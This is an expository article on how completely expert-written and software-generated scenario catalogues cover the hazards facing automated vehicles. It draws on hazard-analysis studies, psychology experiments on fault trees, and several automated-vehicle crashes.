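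The approach is convincing for operation. A crosswind pushes the car sideways, rain reduces the friction between tyre and road, and a puncture reduces a tyre's grip. The association expresses all three effects as the share of available grip that the car is using, and treats control as difficult above about 75%. Engineers do not need to foresee every cause of lost grip, because any cause they miss must act through the same few forces.

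The association's own checks against accident data suggest that the traffic part is less secure. Of 7,567 accidents on German motorways, 6,787 (about 90%) fitted the framework. Another 49 involved road features missing from the Japanese design rules on which the association had based its road layouts. The remaining 731 included wrong-way drivers, cars parked illegally on the hard shoulder, obstacles and animals. The association considers many of these hard for an automated driving system to prevent, and some no doubt are, but the vehicle still has to respond to a deer on the road, which is as physical as a car in the next lane.

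Coverage also varies widely with the accident data. The framework covers six of the 16 American pre-crash categories for the same type of road, but 99.89% of collision scenes between vehicles in Japan. The Japanese comparison excludes pedestrian collisions and single-vehicle accidents, and the remaining 0.11% are scenes without detailed information. The 99.89% figure therefore mostly reflects how broad the categories are.

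Even a grouping based on geometry contains assumptions about which vehicles are on the road. For cars, the framework places surrounding vehicles in eight positions around the automated vehicle. Motorcycles needed two more positions, to the left and right of the automated vehicle, because they can fit beside it in the same lane. The parameter ranges also needed correcting. Based on Japanese road design rules, the smallest curve radius seemed to be 380 m, but map data for the Tokyo area showed many expressway curves with radii of less than 100 m.

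### Alike for which system?

For testing, two concrete scenarios are equivalent if the system passes both or fails both. This definition always gives a finite number of classes, because there are only two, the scenarios the system passes and the ones it fails. Poddey's group imagines an omniscient observer who could draw the boundary between valid and invalid solutions. Validation would then only require checking a design against that boundary. The group says that in reality nobody could determine the boundary, and that it would be too complex to manage even if someone could.

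So the defenders are right that finite classes exist, but this does not help a developer who must define them before testing, from observable features. The developer is betting that scenarios that look alike will have similar outcomes.

According to Poddey and colleagues, what is relevant in a vehicle's surroundings depends on the system's purpose and on how engineers have built it. Metal structures beside the road may matter to a vehicle with radar. Heat radiation may not matter unless a sensor picks it up or it disturbs the equipment. The literature review *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) accordingly has a separate class for scenarios that are critical only for a particular implementation.

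Suppose a catalogue has one entry for "a slower car pulls out ahead", which also covers cars towing a low, empty trailer. This grouping may be harmless for a vehicle whose laser scanner measures the trailer reliably, but it is wrong for one whose camera software overlooks the trailer. If the team tests the second vehicle using a car without a trailer, the vehicle brakes in time and the team marks the entry as tested. The failure is then harder to find than if nobody had written the entry, because an engineer looking for gaps will see that the team has already tested the situation.

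A grouping that works for hazard analysis can fail for testing. The trailer may make no difference in hazard analysis, where the team asks whether a failure to brake would lead to the same safety goal at the same ASIL, but in testing it determines whether the vehicle brakes at all.

Engineers often justify grouping scenarios into a class by assuming that a slight change in the parameters changes the outcome only slightly. If the vehicle copes with gaps of 20 m and 22 m, it should also cope with 21 m. This assumption is reasonable for braking distance. Neurohr's group doubts that it holds for perception that relies on machine learning, because such software can misclassify an object after a minor change in its input. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) also says it is generally unclear whether the results of two similar concrete scenarios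 hold for the points between them.

DGITM proposes a shortcut that needs a stronger assumption. The manufacturer would identify the most severe scenarios in each family, called a "severity envelope", and treat a safe response to those as evidence that the vehicle can handle everything milder. This works if severity increases along a scale, as it does with closing speed when the only question is whether the brakes are strong enough. Visibility is not such a scale for a camera. The engineer's team in the previous section lost the lane markings in bright light from a low sun, and a successful test on a dark night would not have revealed that problem.

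The number of categories is also uncertain, and it affects whether a dataset counts as complete. In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) used a neural network to sort about 14,000 scenarios from German motorways. They did this three times, producing 64, 128 and 253 categories. They then estimated how many scenarios a dataset needs before one can be 95% certain that it includes every known category and any unknown one that makes up at least one scenario in a thousand. The estimates were 3,853 scenarios for 64 categories, 29,986 for 128 and 35,773 for 253. These are approximations, because a full calculation would have taken too much computing. By this standard, the 14,000 scenarios would be enough with 64 categories but far too few with 128.

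A developer who wants to declare the data complete therefore has a reason to prefer few categories, but Roßberg's team warns that too few will group dissimilar scenarios together. The team found no reliable metric for the right number. Its data also contained only the positions and speeds of vehicles, so no number of categories would have separated the car with the trailer from the car without one if both moved the same way.

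The grouping is thus a claim about a particular vehicle, and developers have to support it with evidence. Some evidence can come from physics, as it does for tyre grip, and some from testing several varied members of each class. If the vehicle uses learned perception, developers may need to run many of the tests that the grouping was meant to avoid. A software update can also invalidate a justification that was sound for the previous version.

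### A list with a date on it

Even a perfect grouping would become outdated as traffic changes, so any proof of completeness for real roads would hold only as of a certain date. Experts writing an urban catalogue in 2010 had little reason to include rental e-scooters. A broad entry such as "a road user crosses from the right" would have covered them, but someone would then have to check whether the vehicle treats a person standing on a scooter like a pedestrian, a cyclist or neither. Neurohr and colleagues conclude that developers must monitor vehicles throughout their service life and keep updating the scenarios.

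### Arguing for completeness step by step

Because completeness cannot be proven for the open world, Glasmacher's team proposes a structured argument for it instead. The argument uses goal structuring notation, a type of diagram common in safety engineering, in which a top claim branches into smaller claims that rest on evidence. The team found no earlier argument of this kind for the completeness of a scenario concept.

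The top-level goal is "the scenario concept is complete". A strategy explains how to divide this goal into subgoals, and is valid only if they hold. The team tests each strategy by stating a counter-hypothesis and looking for evidence for or against it. If the evidence confirms the counter-hypothesis, either the strategy is inadequate or the concept is incomplete. If the evidence refutes it, the strategy stands. Regulators, simulation engineers, customers and others can add concerns, which the team breaks down and checks in the same way.

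The trial followed one branch in detail:

- Goal: the scenario concept is complete.
- Strategy: divide every scenario into six layers, which are the road network, roadside structures, temporary changes to either, moving objects, environmental conditions and digital information.
- Subgoal for moving objects: "base scenarios" capture every elementary relation between the automated vehicle and one other road user, such as following it, and combinations of them capture the rest.
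- Counter-hypothesis: some elementary relation fits no base scenario.
- Evidence: an ontology that derives all meaningful combinations of the underlying properties, and recordings of real traffic.

The team used recordings from the inD dataset, which contains 13,499 trajectories of road users at four urban intersections in Germany. They wrote a rule to detect each base scenario and applied the rules to the data. They found 59,253 instances, and every second of the recordings had at least one base scenario assigned to it. The team concluded that the base scenarios were complete for this dataset at this level of abstraction.

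Each rule had to state what a base scenario is, not what it is not. If one category is "vehicle" and the other is "everything else", every object fits and the test cannot detect a gap. Glasmacher's team ruled out such leftover categories unless someone can show that the distinction is sufficient for the system. Excluding them gave the counter-hypothesis a fair chance of success.

Even so, the result is modest. The team reports it by the second, so an interaction that matched no rule could have gone unnoticed if another road user was labelled in the same second. The labels may also be wrong. A car towing a low trailer would be labelled "following" or "crossing", like any other car.

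The team acknowledges most of the limits itself. It assumed a generic system to which only the movements of other road users matter, and it left out perception. It calls the dataset "far away from completeness for a reasonable ODD" and presents the trial as a demonstration of the method. When it rebuilt the recorded movements from the concept's parameters, small deviations remained, and it could not say whether they were acceptable without simulating a specific system. The other layers still needed detailed work. The team also expects any such argument to need regular revision as new types of road user appear and knowledge of traffic changes.

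The structure lets a critic who suspects that an expert-written catalogue is missing something point to the layer, strategy or evidence at fault, and the developer has to answer that specific objection. It does not settle how much evidence is enough. Song, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *In the Driver's Seat*, interviewed testing specialists at nine companies in six countries, and none reported an established method for deciding when scenario coverage is sufficient. A system analyst at a vehicle manufacturer in Sweden already used goal structuring notation to organise test evidence, but still found it difficult to say what should count as "safe enough" at the top of the diagram.

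## What evidence is there that experts leave situations out?

When two teams separately list the hazards of the same system, comparing their lists shows at least what one team found and the other did not, which can't be learned from a single catalogue. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) compares two such lists, which the UK Ministry of Defence had when two companies competed for an equipment contract.

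### Two contractors, one requirement

Both contractors were designing equipment for a mobile land platform. They worked from the same statement of user needs and the same defence safety standard, and both used HAZOP, checklists and their experience of similar projects. One company recorded 344 hours on three tasks related to hazard identification, and the other recorded 350. A ministry assessor judged the main safety engineers at both companies competent. Effort and skill therefore explain little of the difference between their hazard lists.

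An independent safety auditor matched the two contractors' hazard lists halfway through the assessment phase. A second auditor, who had not seen the first one's results, did the same at the end. Some entries were easy to match, such as "exposure to excessive noise" and "high audible noise level". Others were harder. One contractor had separate entries for stressful working conditions, inadequate training and inadequate technical manuals, while the other had only "human error". Some hazards had no match. Only the first contractor listed excessive vibration, and only the second listed inadequate ventilation, although neither hazard is obscure.

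| Hazards | Midpoint, all | Midpoint, without optional features | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| listed by contractor 1 | 46 | 45 | 40 |
| listed by contractor 2 | 40 | 33 | 41 |
| listed by both | 22 | 22 | 35 |
| listed by at least one | 64 | 56 | 46 |
| estimated total | 84 | 67.5 | 47 |

At the midpoint, with the optional features included, contractor 1 had found 55% of the hazards on contractor 2's list, and contractor 2 had found 48% of those on contractor 1's. The customer later dropped those features.

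### Estimating what both teams missed

The last row of the table gives an estimate of the total number of hazards, including those on neither list. Caseley and his co-authors calculated it by capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count animals. They catch, tag and release some animals. If half the animals in a later catch have tags, the first catch probably contained about half the population.

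For hazards, let N be the unknown total, N₁ and N₂ the numbers that the two teams found, and N₁₂ the number that both found. If the teams worked independently and every hazard was equally easy to find, team 1 should have found the same share of team 2's list as of all hazards:

N₁₂ / N₂ = N₁ / N, and so N = N₁ × N₂ / N₁₂

At the midpoint, this gives an estimate of 46 × 40 / 22, or about 84 hazards. The contractors had found 64 between them, so about 20 were on neither list. Without the optional features, the estimate is 67.5 and they had found 56, a gap of 11 or 12. At the end, the estimate is 40 × 41 / 35, or about 47, and they had found 46, so only one hazard seems to be missing.

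Some of this improvement came from further work, since contractor 2's list grew by eight entries, excluding optional features. But contractor 1's list shrank by five, and the combined total fell from 56 to 46, so the lists converged partly because entries disappeared or the contractors merged them. The change of auditor may also have affected the result. If the second auditor had rejected five of the 35 matches, the estimated total would have been about 55 hazards, with 51 found, and the estimated number of unlisted hazards would have risen from one to four.

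The formula also depends on every hazard being equally easy to find, which is seldom true. Suppose a system has 60 hazards. Both teams are certain to find 30 of them, and each team has a one-in-five chance of finding any one of the other 30. On average, each team lists 36 hazards, and about 31 appear on both lists. The teams have found about 41 hazards between them, and the formula estimates a total of about 42. They would conclude that they had missed about one hazard, when they had actually missed about 19.

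The contractors' final figures, 47 hazards estimated and 46 found, are much like those in this example. They are equally consistent with two nearly complete lists and with two lists that miss the same hazards. Caseley and colleagues acknowledge this bias, which is a concern here because the contractors used similar techniques and had comparable experience, so they probably found the same hazards easy to identify.

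Differences between the designs, by contrast, raise the estimate. A hazard that exists in only one design does not belong on the other team's list, but the formula counts its absence as an omission. At the midpoint, without the optional features, 23 hazards appeared only on contractor 1's list and 11 only on contractor 2's. If eight of the 23 and four of the 11 were specific to one design, the estimated number missed by both would fall from 11.5 to about five. The paper attributes some of the discrepancy to different designs but does not quantify that share. Design differences cannot explain all of the discrepancy, because the ministry told the winning contractor about some hazards that the contractor had probably overlooked.

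Caseley's group concludes that it may be reasonable to expect to find about 85% of hazards early in a project. That figure comes from the final comparison and some earlier studies, and it could be too high because of the bias towards easy hazards.

### Hazard studies checked against accidents

Another way to find omissions is to compare an analysis with actual accidents. The Finnish researcher Jouko Suokas did this in a dissertation on industrial safety. He also had separate analysts study the same object and compared each method's findings with those of other methods.

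Caseley's group reports that different analysts using HAZOP identified all the same hazards in only one of three experiments. Agreement fell to as little as 50% when Suokas also counted events that could lead to an accident and permanent conditions that made one more likely. HAZOP found 89% of what all the methods combined found within its intended scope, but only 71% of what appeared in accident reports. In one case, analysts missed over 40% of a subsystem's hazards.

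Suokas, in *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis* (1985), traced many omissions to the way analysts search. He described the search procedures of the two methods he tested, HAZOP and work safety analysis, as closer to a heuristic than to an algorithm. Bagschik's group criticised scenario writing in much the same way 32 years later. But HAZOP already structures the search with guide words, so Suokas's results suggest that structure alone does not prevent omissions. He also found that the analyses produced a great deal of useful information for preventing accidents.

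Suokas and Pyy made a larger comparison later, in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions* (1988). They collected 51 descriptions of accidents and disturbances from seven Finnish process plants and another 18 from a data bank. For each event, they asked which contributing factors an analyst would have identified by applying HAZOP, FMEA or one of two other methods to the whole plant. They estimated that the analyst would have identified 55% of the factors overall, including 66% of physical factors, 49% of human factors and 33% of those related to management and information. Maintenance errors, design errors and operators' misreadings of the state of the process were the hardest to identify.

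The researchers estimated these percentages by judgement, because nobody had carried out the plant-wide analyses they imagined. Knowing how an accident happened may have made its causes look easier to foresee, and if so, the true shares would be lower. The pattern is still relevant to automated vehicles, because a team that works through a vehicle's functions one at a time can easily miss a sensor left badly calibrated after a repair, or a remote operator who misunderstands what the vehicle is doing.

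Chemical companies that run the same process at several sites also provide a natural version of the two-contractor comparison. Schmidt and Herbig, in *PHAs at Identical Plants* (2019), compared the hazard studies of two such processes and found that a hazard was as likely to appear in only one site's study as in every site's study. If there were three sites, for example, and each site's team independently had about a 63% chance of finding any given hazard, their studies would show this pattern, and all three teams would miss about 5% of hazards.

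Schmidt and Herbig warn that nominally identical plants are rarely identical in practice, so some of the differences may be justified. Teams also use different methods and judge likelihood and consequences differently, much as the groups in Khastgir's workshop disagreed about ratings. Schmidt and Herbig still treat the differences as evidence that teams can overlook hazards. They value HAZOP because it imposes discipline and records a team's judgements, but they reject the idea that its results are objective.

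### Would more experts close the gap?

More experts would find more hazards. If each team independently found 55% of all hazards, two teams would miss about 20% between them and four would miss about 4%. These figures again assume that all hazards are equally easy to find. In the example with 60 hazards, where they are not, two teams miss 19, five miss about 10 and ten still miss about three. If each team took roughly 350 hours, as the contractors did, ten teams would need about 3,500 hours.

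Adding people with the same training will not reveal any hazards that nobody with that training would think of. Choosing more experienced analysts does not reliably help either. In one of Suokas's cases, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards.

People who use different techniques should find more hazards together than people who use the same one, because some techniques are poor at revealing certain hazards. Oil and gas companies sometimes ask someone outside the original team to do a "cold eyes" review. *Comparing PHA Review Techniques* (2012) compares the results of actual HAZOP meetings with those of a cold eyes review based on structured what-if questions. It cites investigations of past incidents as evidence that review meetings miss some hazards, and criticises companies that treat a completed meeting as proof that every hazard was found.

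Changing the method does not always help. Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and co-authors applied FMEA and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to the same forward collision avoidance system, which warns or brakes when a car is about to hit something ahead. STPA looks for control actions that would be unsafe. The two methods gave similar results, which is mildly reassuring, but they could agree because both found nearly everything or because both missed the same things.

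### Do experts notice what is missing?

Developers often ask experts to review a catalogue that someone else wrote. To find gaps, the reviewers must notice what is missing, and psychologists have tested how well people do this.

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published an experiment with a fault tree, a diagram that breaks a failure down into its possible causes. Their tree showed why a car might fail to start. The full version had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine, and mischief such as vandalism) and a seventh for "all other problems". Some students saw the full version, while others saw one of two shortened versions, each missing three of the six main branches. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch they could see.

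Anyone who noticed that the starting system, ignition and mischief were missing should have moved those causes to "all other problems". Students who saw the full diagram gave these three branches 39% of failures and "other" 7.8%, so "other" should have risen to 46.8% when the branches disappeared. It rose only to 14%. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), report the figures for both shortened versions and for a group of professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience on average:

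| Group and missing branches | "Other" with full diagram | "Other" with branches missing | Expected "other" |
|---|---|---|---|
| students: starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The expected figures come from people who saw the full diagram rather than from repair records, so the experiment measured whether people allowed for the missing branches, not whether their estimates matched real breakdowns.

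Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students, but in their data the mechanics did a little better than that suggests. With the same three branches missing, the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "other", while the students moved about 16%. The size of that advantage is uncertain because the groups of mechanics were small, with 13 people seeing the full diagram and 16 the shortened one. But even people who repaired cars for a living failed to account for more than half of the missing share, although they were familiar with ignition faults.

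A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), supports this more moderate reading. People who knew more about the subject made smaller errors but still did not fully allow for the missing branches.

The error has three possible explanations. People may not think of causes that the diagram leaves out. They may find the categories ambiguous and, for instance, put a loose cable under "battery" when the ignition branch is missing. Or they may trust whoever drew the diagram to have included everything important. Russo and Kolzow tested all three explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994). They varied how credible the story behind the diagram was, and studied separately which causes people thought of and how they sorted them. People made the error mainly because they did not think of the unmentioned causes. Ambiguous categories made the error worse, and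 trust in the diagram explained none of it.

Because the problem lies in what comes to mind and not in misplaced trust, warning reviewers that the catalogue might be incomplete may not be enough. They would probably do better to write their own lists before they see the catalogue. A developer could then compare the lists, as the defence auditors did.

Among participants with less knowledge in the 2000 study, those asked to think of many causes gave "all other problems" a smaller share than those asked for only a few. Thinking of many was harder, and they seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that few causes remained. Participants with more knowledge relied on the causes they had recalled. A junior engineer who runs out of ideas late in a workshop could therefore mistake tiredness for a sign that the list is nearly complete.

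Personal experience can also limit which situations experts consider. *Facts vs. Fears* cites research in which people living on flood plains tended to treat the worst flood they remembered as the worst they needed to worry about. Engineers who build scenarios from their own driving may do something similar with the worst weather or traffic they have seen.

Slovic's group also describes engineers who knew about the individual parts of an accident but overlooked how they could combine. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their electrical cables were too close together. The designers of the DC-10 airliner had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital control systems. Both cases are closer to the problem Bagschik's group describes, where familiar elements combine in ways nobody has considered,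 than to the appearance of an unknown object.

### Three failures on public roads

Crashes involving automated vehicles are evidence that a scenario catalogue left a situation out, but only when the developers had not planned for that situation. If they had, and the vehicle still handled it badly, a longer catalogue would not have helped.

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was then more than 100 m away, travelling at about 70 km/h, and hard braking would have stopped it in under 30 m. But the software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the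 record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path.

The board found that Uber's design did not allow for pedestrians who cross the road away from a crosswalk. This situation is ordinary, since roughly three-quarters of pedestrian deaths in the United States happen away from intersections, and no one needs a special method to think of it. An engineer at Uber may have listed it without the company acting on it, so the crash is stronger evidence that the design left the situation out than that nobody thought of it.

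Other causes were unrelated to a missing scenario. Uber had programmed the system to wait one second after it detected an imminent collision, so that it would not brake for false alarms. The company had also disabled the car's original emergency braking while its own system was driving, and relied on a human operator to intervene, but the operator was looking at a phone.

The San Francisco crash of 2 October 2023 was more unusual. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 m. Engineers from the consultancy Exponent examined the crash for an inquiry that Cruise commissioned. They found that the system had misclassified the impact as a side collision and pulled over because that was its programmed response to one.

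Cruise had clearly foreseen collisions, and moving out of traffic after a minor one is sensible. But the system had no effective safeguard against moving off when a collision had left a person under the car. Of the three cases, this is the best example of a missing combination, although recognition also failed. The system briefly detected the woman's legs but did not keep tracking her. In its recall notice, Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Engineers who build a catalogue from their own experience on the road would probably never see one.

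A recent case involves school buses. American drivers must stop when a school bus puts out its stop sign and flashes its red lights to let children on or off. In September 2025, a robotaxi from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, drove around a stopped bus in Atlanta. The school district in Austin, Texas, later reported 19 illegal passes by Waymo vehicles during that school year. Five happened in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software to fix the problem. In December, the company recalled the software in about 3,000 vehicles.

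This was mainly a failure in a known situation. School buses are common, the law is explicit and Waymo had designed its vehicles to stop for them. The Atlanta incident may also have involved a more specific situation that had been left out. Waymo said that its vehicle had approached the bus from an angle at which the lights and stop sign were not visible. A catalogue could include "stopped school bus" but omit approaches from such an angle.

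The three incidents show that catalogues can omit common situations as well as rare ones, and that some failures would have happened even with a complete catalogue. Three incidents cannot show how often catalogues have gaps, especially since all three became well known because something went wrong.

### Tests on driving itself

Most of the measured evidence comes from defence equipment, process plants and laboratory experiments, so it is uncertain how well it applies to driving. Omissions could be more common in driving because a HAZOP team can follow a chemical plant's fixed layout pipe by pipe, while a public road has no such boundary. They could also be less common, because nearly every engineer drives and few have operated a chemical reactor. The industrial studies also counted missed hazards or causes of accidents, not missed driving situations.

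*Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2017) reports that the engineers who analysed the unmanned hard-shoulder vehicle found it difficult to consider everything relevant, even though the vehicle had few functions. It warns that relying on expert knowledge alone might lead to missed scenarios and unsafe systems. This is an informed judgement based on their experience, but the paper does not count the missed scenarios. The project had experts challenge the hazardous scenarios already on the list, which is better suited to finding wrong entries than missing ones.

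*Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI* (2024) comes closer to counting what experts miss. It reports that an analysis supported by generative AI found on average 20% more hazards than a conventional manual one. If all the additional hazards were real and distinct, the manual analysis found at most 83% of the hazards. But a list also becomes longer when someone splits one hazard into several, as the defence contractors' entries for "human error" showed. A higher total is therefore weak evidence of omissions unless someone matches the entries in the two lists and checks the extra ones.

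Recorded driving can provide an outside check on experts' lists of scenarios. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) applied ten scenario categories, such as approaching a slower vehicle, to driving data. About 75% of the moments in the recordings fitted at least one category. Further investigation would be needed to tell whether the remaining 25% contained an important missing category. Adding a category for "no vehicle ahead" would have raised the figure to 100%, but this is the kind of catch-all category that Glasmacher's team ruled out.

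In *Evaluation of the Quality of Safety and Risk Analysis* (1988), Suokas objected that critics often had no sound basis for calling safety analysis incomplete, because researchers had rarely evaluated its methods. The objection still applies to expert-written scenario catalogues. None of the driving studies above had independent teams list scenarios for the same operational design domain, matched the lists entry by entry and then checked them against events on the road. The last step would be the hardest because, as Czarnecki points out in *Systematizing the Unusual* (2026), rare road hazards seldom appear in controlled tests or in data from vehicle fleets. A team could therefore miss many of these hazards and still do well against an ordinary set of recordings.

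## What changes when software generates the combinations from expert knowledge?

Experts don't have time to discuss every combination of road layout, weather and manoeuvre, so one remedy is for people to supply the parts and software to combine them. The Braunschweig researchers tried this twice, first with a database for one very limited vehicle and then with an ontology of German motorways.

### A database for one slow vehicle

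The limited vehicle is the unmanned hard-shoulder vehicle from the earlier sections, which the aFAS project developed. Bagschik and colleagues presented their method for it at a 2016 conference. The vehicle has four operating modes. In Manual Mode, a person drives it like any other lorry. In Follow Mode, it drives itself about 100 m behind a lead vehicle. In Coupled Mode, it stays much closer so that the pair can pass slip roads together. In Safe Halt, it stops or remains at a standstill.

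In this method, a potentially hazardous event consists of a mode, a malfunction and a scene. The team found the malfunctions with a skill graph, a diagram of what the vehicle must be able to do, regardless of the technology it uses. The main tasks, such as following the lead vehicle, are at the top, and arrows connect each task to the skills it depends on, down to the sensors and actuators. For example, "select relevant object" depends on the skills of perceiving objects and perceiving the edges of the hard shoulder, because an object beyond those edges may not matter.

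The team then applied guide words to each skill, as in HAZOP, but with separate sets for perception, planning and action. For example, "too large" applies to a measured distance, "physically not possible" to a planned turn rate, and "absent" to braking. This yielded 37 malfunctions for the 16 functions.

The scenes came from a short list of features:

- boundaries to the left and right of the vehicle: solid marking, dashed marking, guardrail or turf
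- width of the hard shoulder, curvature and weather: each valid or invalid
- traffic: moving, with no speed limit
- object on the hard shoulder: none, a solid object such as a car, or a vulnerable one such as a person
- the vehicle itself: stopped, at 10 km/h or at 80 km/h

"Invalid" values are outside the limits the team designed the vehicle for. The team included them on purpose, to find scenes that are dangerous even though nothing has malfunctioned.

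The database paired every malfunction with every scene in every mode. Its total of 5,328 events per mode corresponds to 37 malfunctions in 144 scenes, although the paper's text gives 145. Software then discarded the events it could rule out, and experts judged the rest.

| Mode | Generated | Relevant after filtering | Judged hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual Mode | 5,328 | 373 | 238 |
| Safe Halt | 5,328 | 344 | 105 |
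| Follow Mode | 5,328 | 377 | 170 |
| Coupled Mode | 5,328 | 368 | 237 |
| Total | 21,312 | 1,462 | 750 |

In one of the 750 scenarios, the vehicle is driving in Follow Mode at 10 km/h and fails to treat a person or animal on the hard shoulder as relevant. Graubohm and colleagues later described the 750 as the scenarios left for people to assess after filtering, but the original table shows that people had to assess 1,462.

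The filters removed 93% of the events, so the result depends on them at least as much as on the combining. Four major filters account for 19,169 of the 19,850 discarded events, and the paper does not explain the other 681. One removed events involving a function that the vehicle does not use in that mode. Another removed events with more than one thing wrong at once, and a third removed events that made no sense, such as overlooking an object where there is none. The last removed scenes that cannot occur in a mode, mainly those at 80 km/h, because the automated modes are limited to 10 km/h. This filter alone removed half the events in each automated mode.

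The filter against multiple failures, which follows ISO 26262, removed 3,744 events. Because the team counted invalid weather as a failure in its own right, the filter dropped every event in which the vehicle overlooks an object in weather it was not built for, even though bad weather is one of the more likely reasons for overlooking an object. The experts had listed both parts of this combination, and the software had combined them before the filter removed the result.

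Bagschik and colleagues did not prove completeness and wrote that, as far as they knew, "there is no measure for completeness". They planned to compare the generated hazards with those found by a team of experts. The project produced an expert-written analysis of the same vehicle, *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle*. Graubohm and colleagues counted 14 distinct operational scenarios underlying that analysis, compared with 108 relevant scenes in the database. Many of the generated events lead to the same hazard and the same ASIL, so the difference doesn't show that the experts missed anything. Graubohm's team compared the two procedures but did not match their hazards one by one.

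### Thirty-seven causes and six effects

The repetition was a nuisance in itself. For example, the database combined the width of the hard shoulder with every acceleration fault, even though the width has no effect on how well the vehicle accelerates.

Graubohm and colleagues removed much of this repetition by starting from what a bystander would see. Suppose an automated vehicle on a two-lane road drifts towards oncoming traffic. The cause could be poor lane detection, a wrong position on the map, a badly planned path or a steering fault, but the hazard is the same. Each of the 37 malfunctions fits one of the six deviations listed in the first section, such as improper acceleration. Pairing each scene with the six deviations instead of the 37 malfunctions reduces the number of events. For the hard-shoulder vehicle, it would fall from 5,328 to 864 per mode.

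The team tried this on a scenario in which a pedestrian steps onto a city street from behind an obstruction and waits in the middle for the automated vehicle to pass. Five deviations applied, a manageable number for the experts, who found three scenarios hazardous to the pedestrian and two hazardous to the passengers.

With this saving, the list no longer shows which function caused each hazard, so engineers have to trace that afterwards. The number of scenes also stays the same. Graubohm's team reports that even for a single type of road, software generates too many operational scenarios for people to analyse. The team therefore recommends starting with a reduced set early in development and analysing an exhaustive one later. Someone has to choose the reduced set, and the project still depends on that choice until the later analysis is done.

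### How finer scenes lower the rating

Software that combines many features can easily produce the overly fine scenes described in the first section, whose low exposure lowers the ASIL. Take the motorway cut-in with no driver to step in, so that severity is S3 and controllability is C3. Suppose a car makes 500 trips a year and another car pulls out ahead of it once on each trip. A catalogue could treat this as one situation. It could also divide it evenly among ten combinations of light and weather, then among ten types of vehicle, and then among ten road layouts:

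| Entries in the catalogue | How often each occurs | Exposure | S + E + C | ASIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 times a year | E4 | 10 | D |
| 10 | 50 times a year | E3 | 9 | C |
| 100 | 5 times a year | E2 | 8 | B |
| 1,000 | once in two years | E1 | 7 | A |

Real situations do not divide this evenly, but the effect is the same. In every row, the car meets 500 cut-ins a year, and a failure to brake is just as deadly. A safety goal takes the highest ASIL of the events that lead to it, so if every entry has fallen to A, the goal falls to A too. To avoid this, a team can rate the situation before dividing it, or add up the exposure of all entries that lead to the same goal.

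People have an incentive to avoid high ratings. *Development and Validation of Functional Model of a Cruise Control System* (2016) attributes its ASIL C ratings mostly to high exposure, because cars spend so much time on city roads and highways. It argues that a malfunction at high speed on a city road is much rarer, and that a high rating makes safety tests more expensive. High speed on a city road may well be rare, but the argument also counts the rarity of the malfunction, and exposure concerns only how common the situation is.

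*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) likewise lets developers add factors to a scenario's definition if the first estimate is too conservative, which may lower the exposure, but it requires data to support the parameters, especially for high-risk scenarios. Kemmann criticises an earlier method whose precise models of situations tended to give lower ASILs. Under ISO 26262, situations should be only as detailed as necessary, and Kemmann found no argument that the method's level of detail was necessary. Broad entries are also easier to rate because, as *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) points out, engineers can look up the exposure of many situations in standard tables.

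Dividing a situation can still be right. In the expert-written analysis of the hard-shoulder vehicle, one hazard was that the vehicle might roll slowly into the right-hand lane. The experts made two entries for this hazard, which separated different dangers without changing the exposure rating. In a convoy of lorries, the first lorry hides the vehicle from the second, so the second has less time to react (C2), but it would only touch the vehicle slightly (S2). A car driver would see the vehicle easily (C1), but a collision could be fatal (S3). Both situations arise on every deployment (E4), so the ratings in each entry added up to 8, or ASIL B. A single entry with the worse value for each rating would have added up to 9, or ASIL C, for an accident that nobody expected.

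In *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020) propose to stop deriving safety goals from a list of situations. They consider the number of situations virtually infinite unless the operational design domain is very limited, and note that exposure depends partly on the automated vehicle's own decisions. For instance, a vehicle designed to avoid braking harder than 3 m/s² will drive so that it seldom needs to brake much harder.

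The alternative sets a maximum frequency for each class of consequence, such as fatal or severe injuries. Developers then sort all possible incidents into types, for example collisions with a pedestrian below and above 10 km/h. For each class, the frequencies contributed by all incident types must add up to less than the maximum. Dividing one type into ten leaves this sum unchanged, so it doesn't help developers meet the limit.

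The types can also be complete by definition, because the developers divide everything that could happen among them. But an engineer cannot learn from a type such as "collision with a pedestrian above 10 km/h" that the pedestrian may come from behind a parked van. Warg and colleagues expect developers to keep analysing scenarios when they design the vehicle to meet the goals, so the problem of finding scenarios moves to that later stage.

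### From entries to concepts

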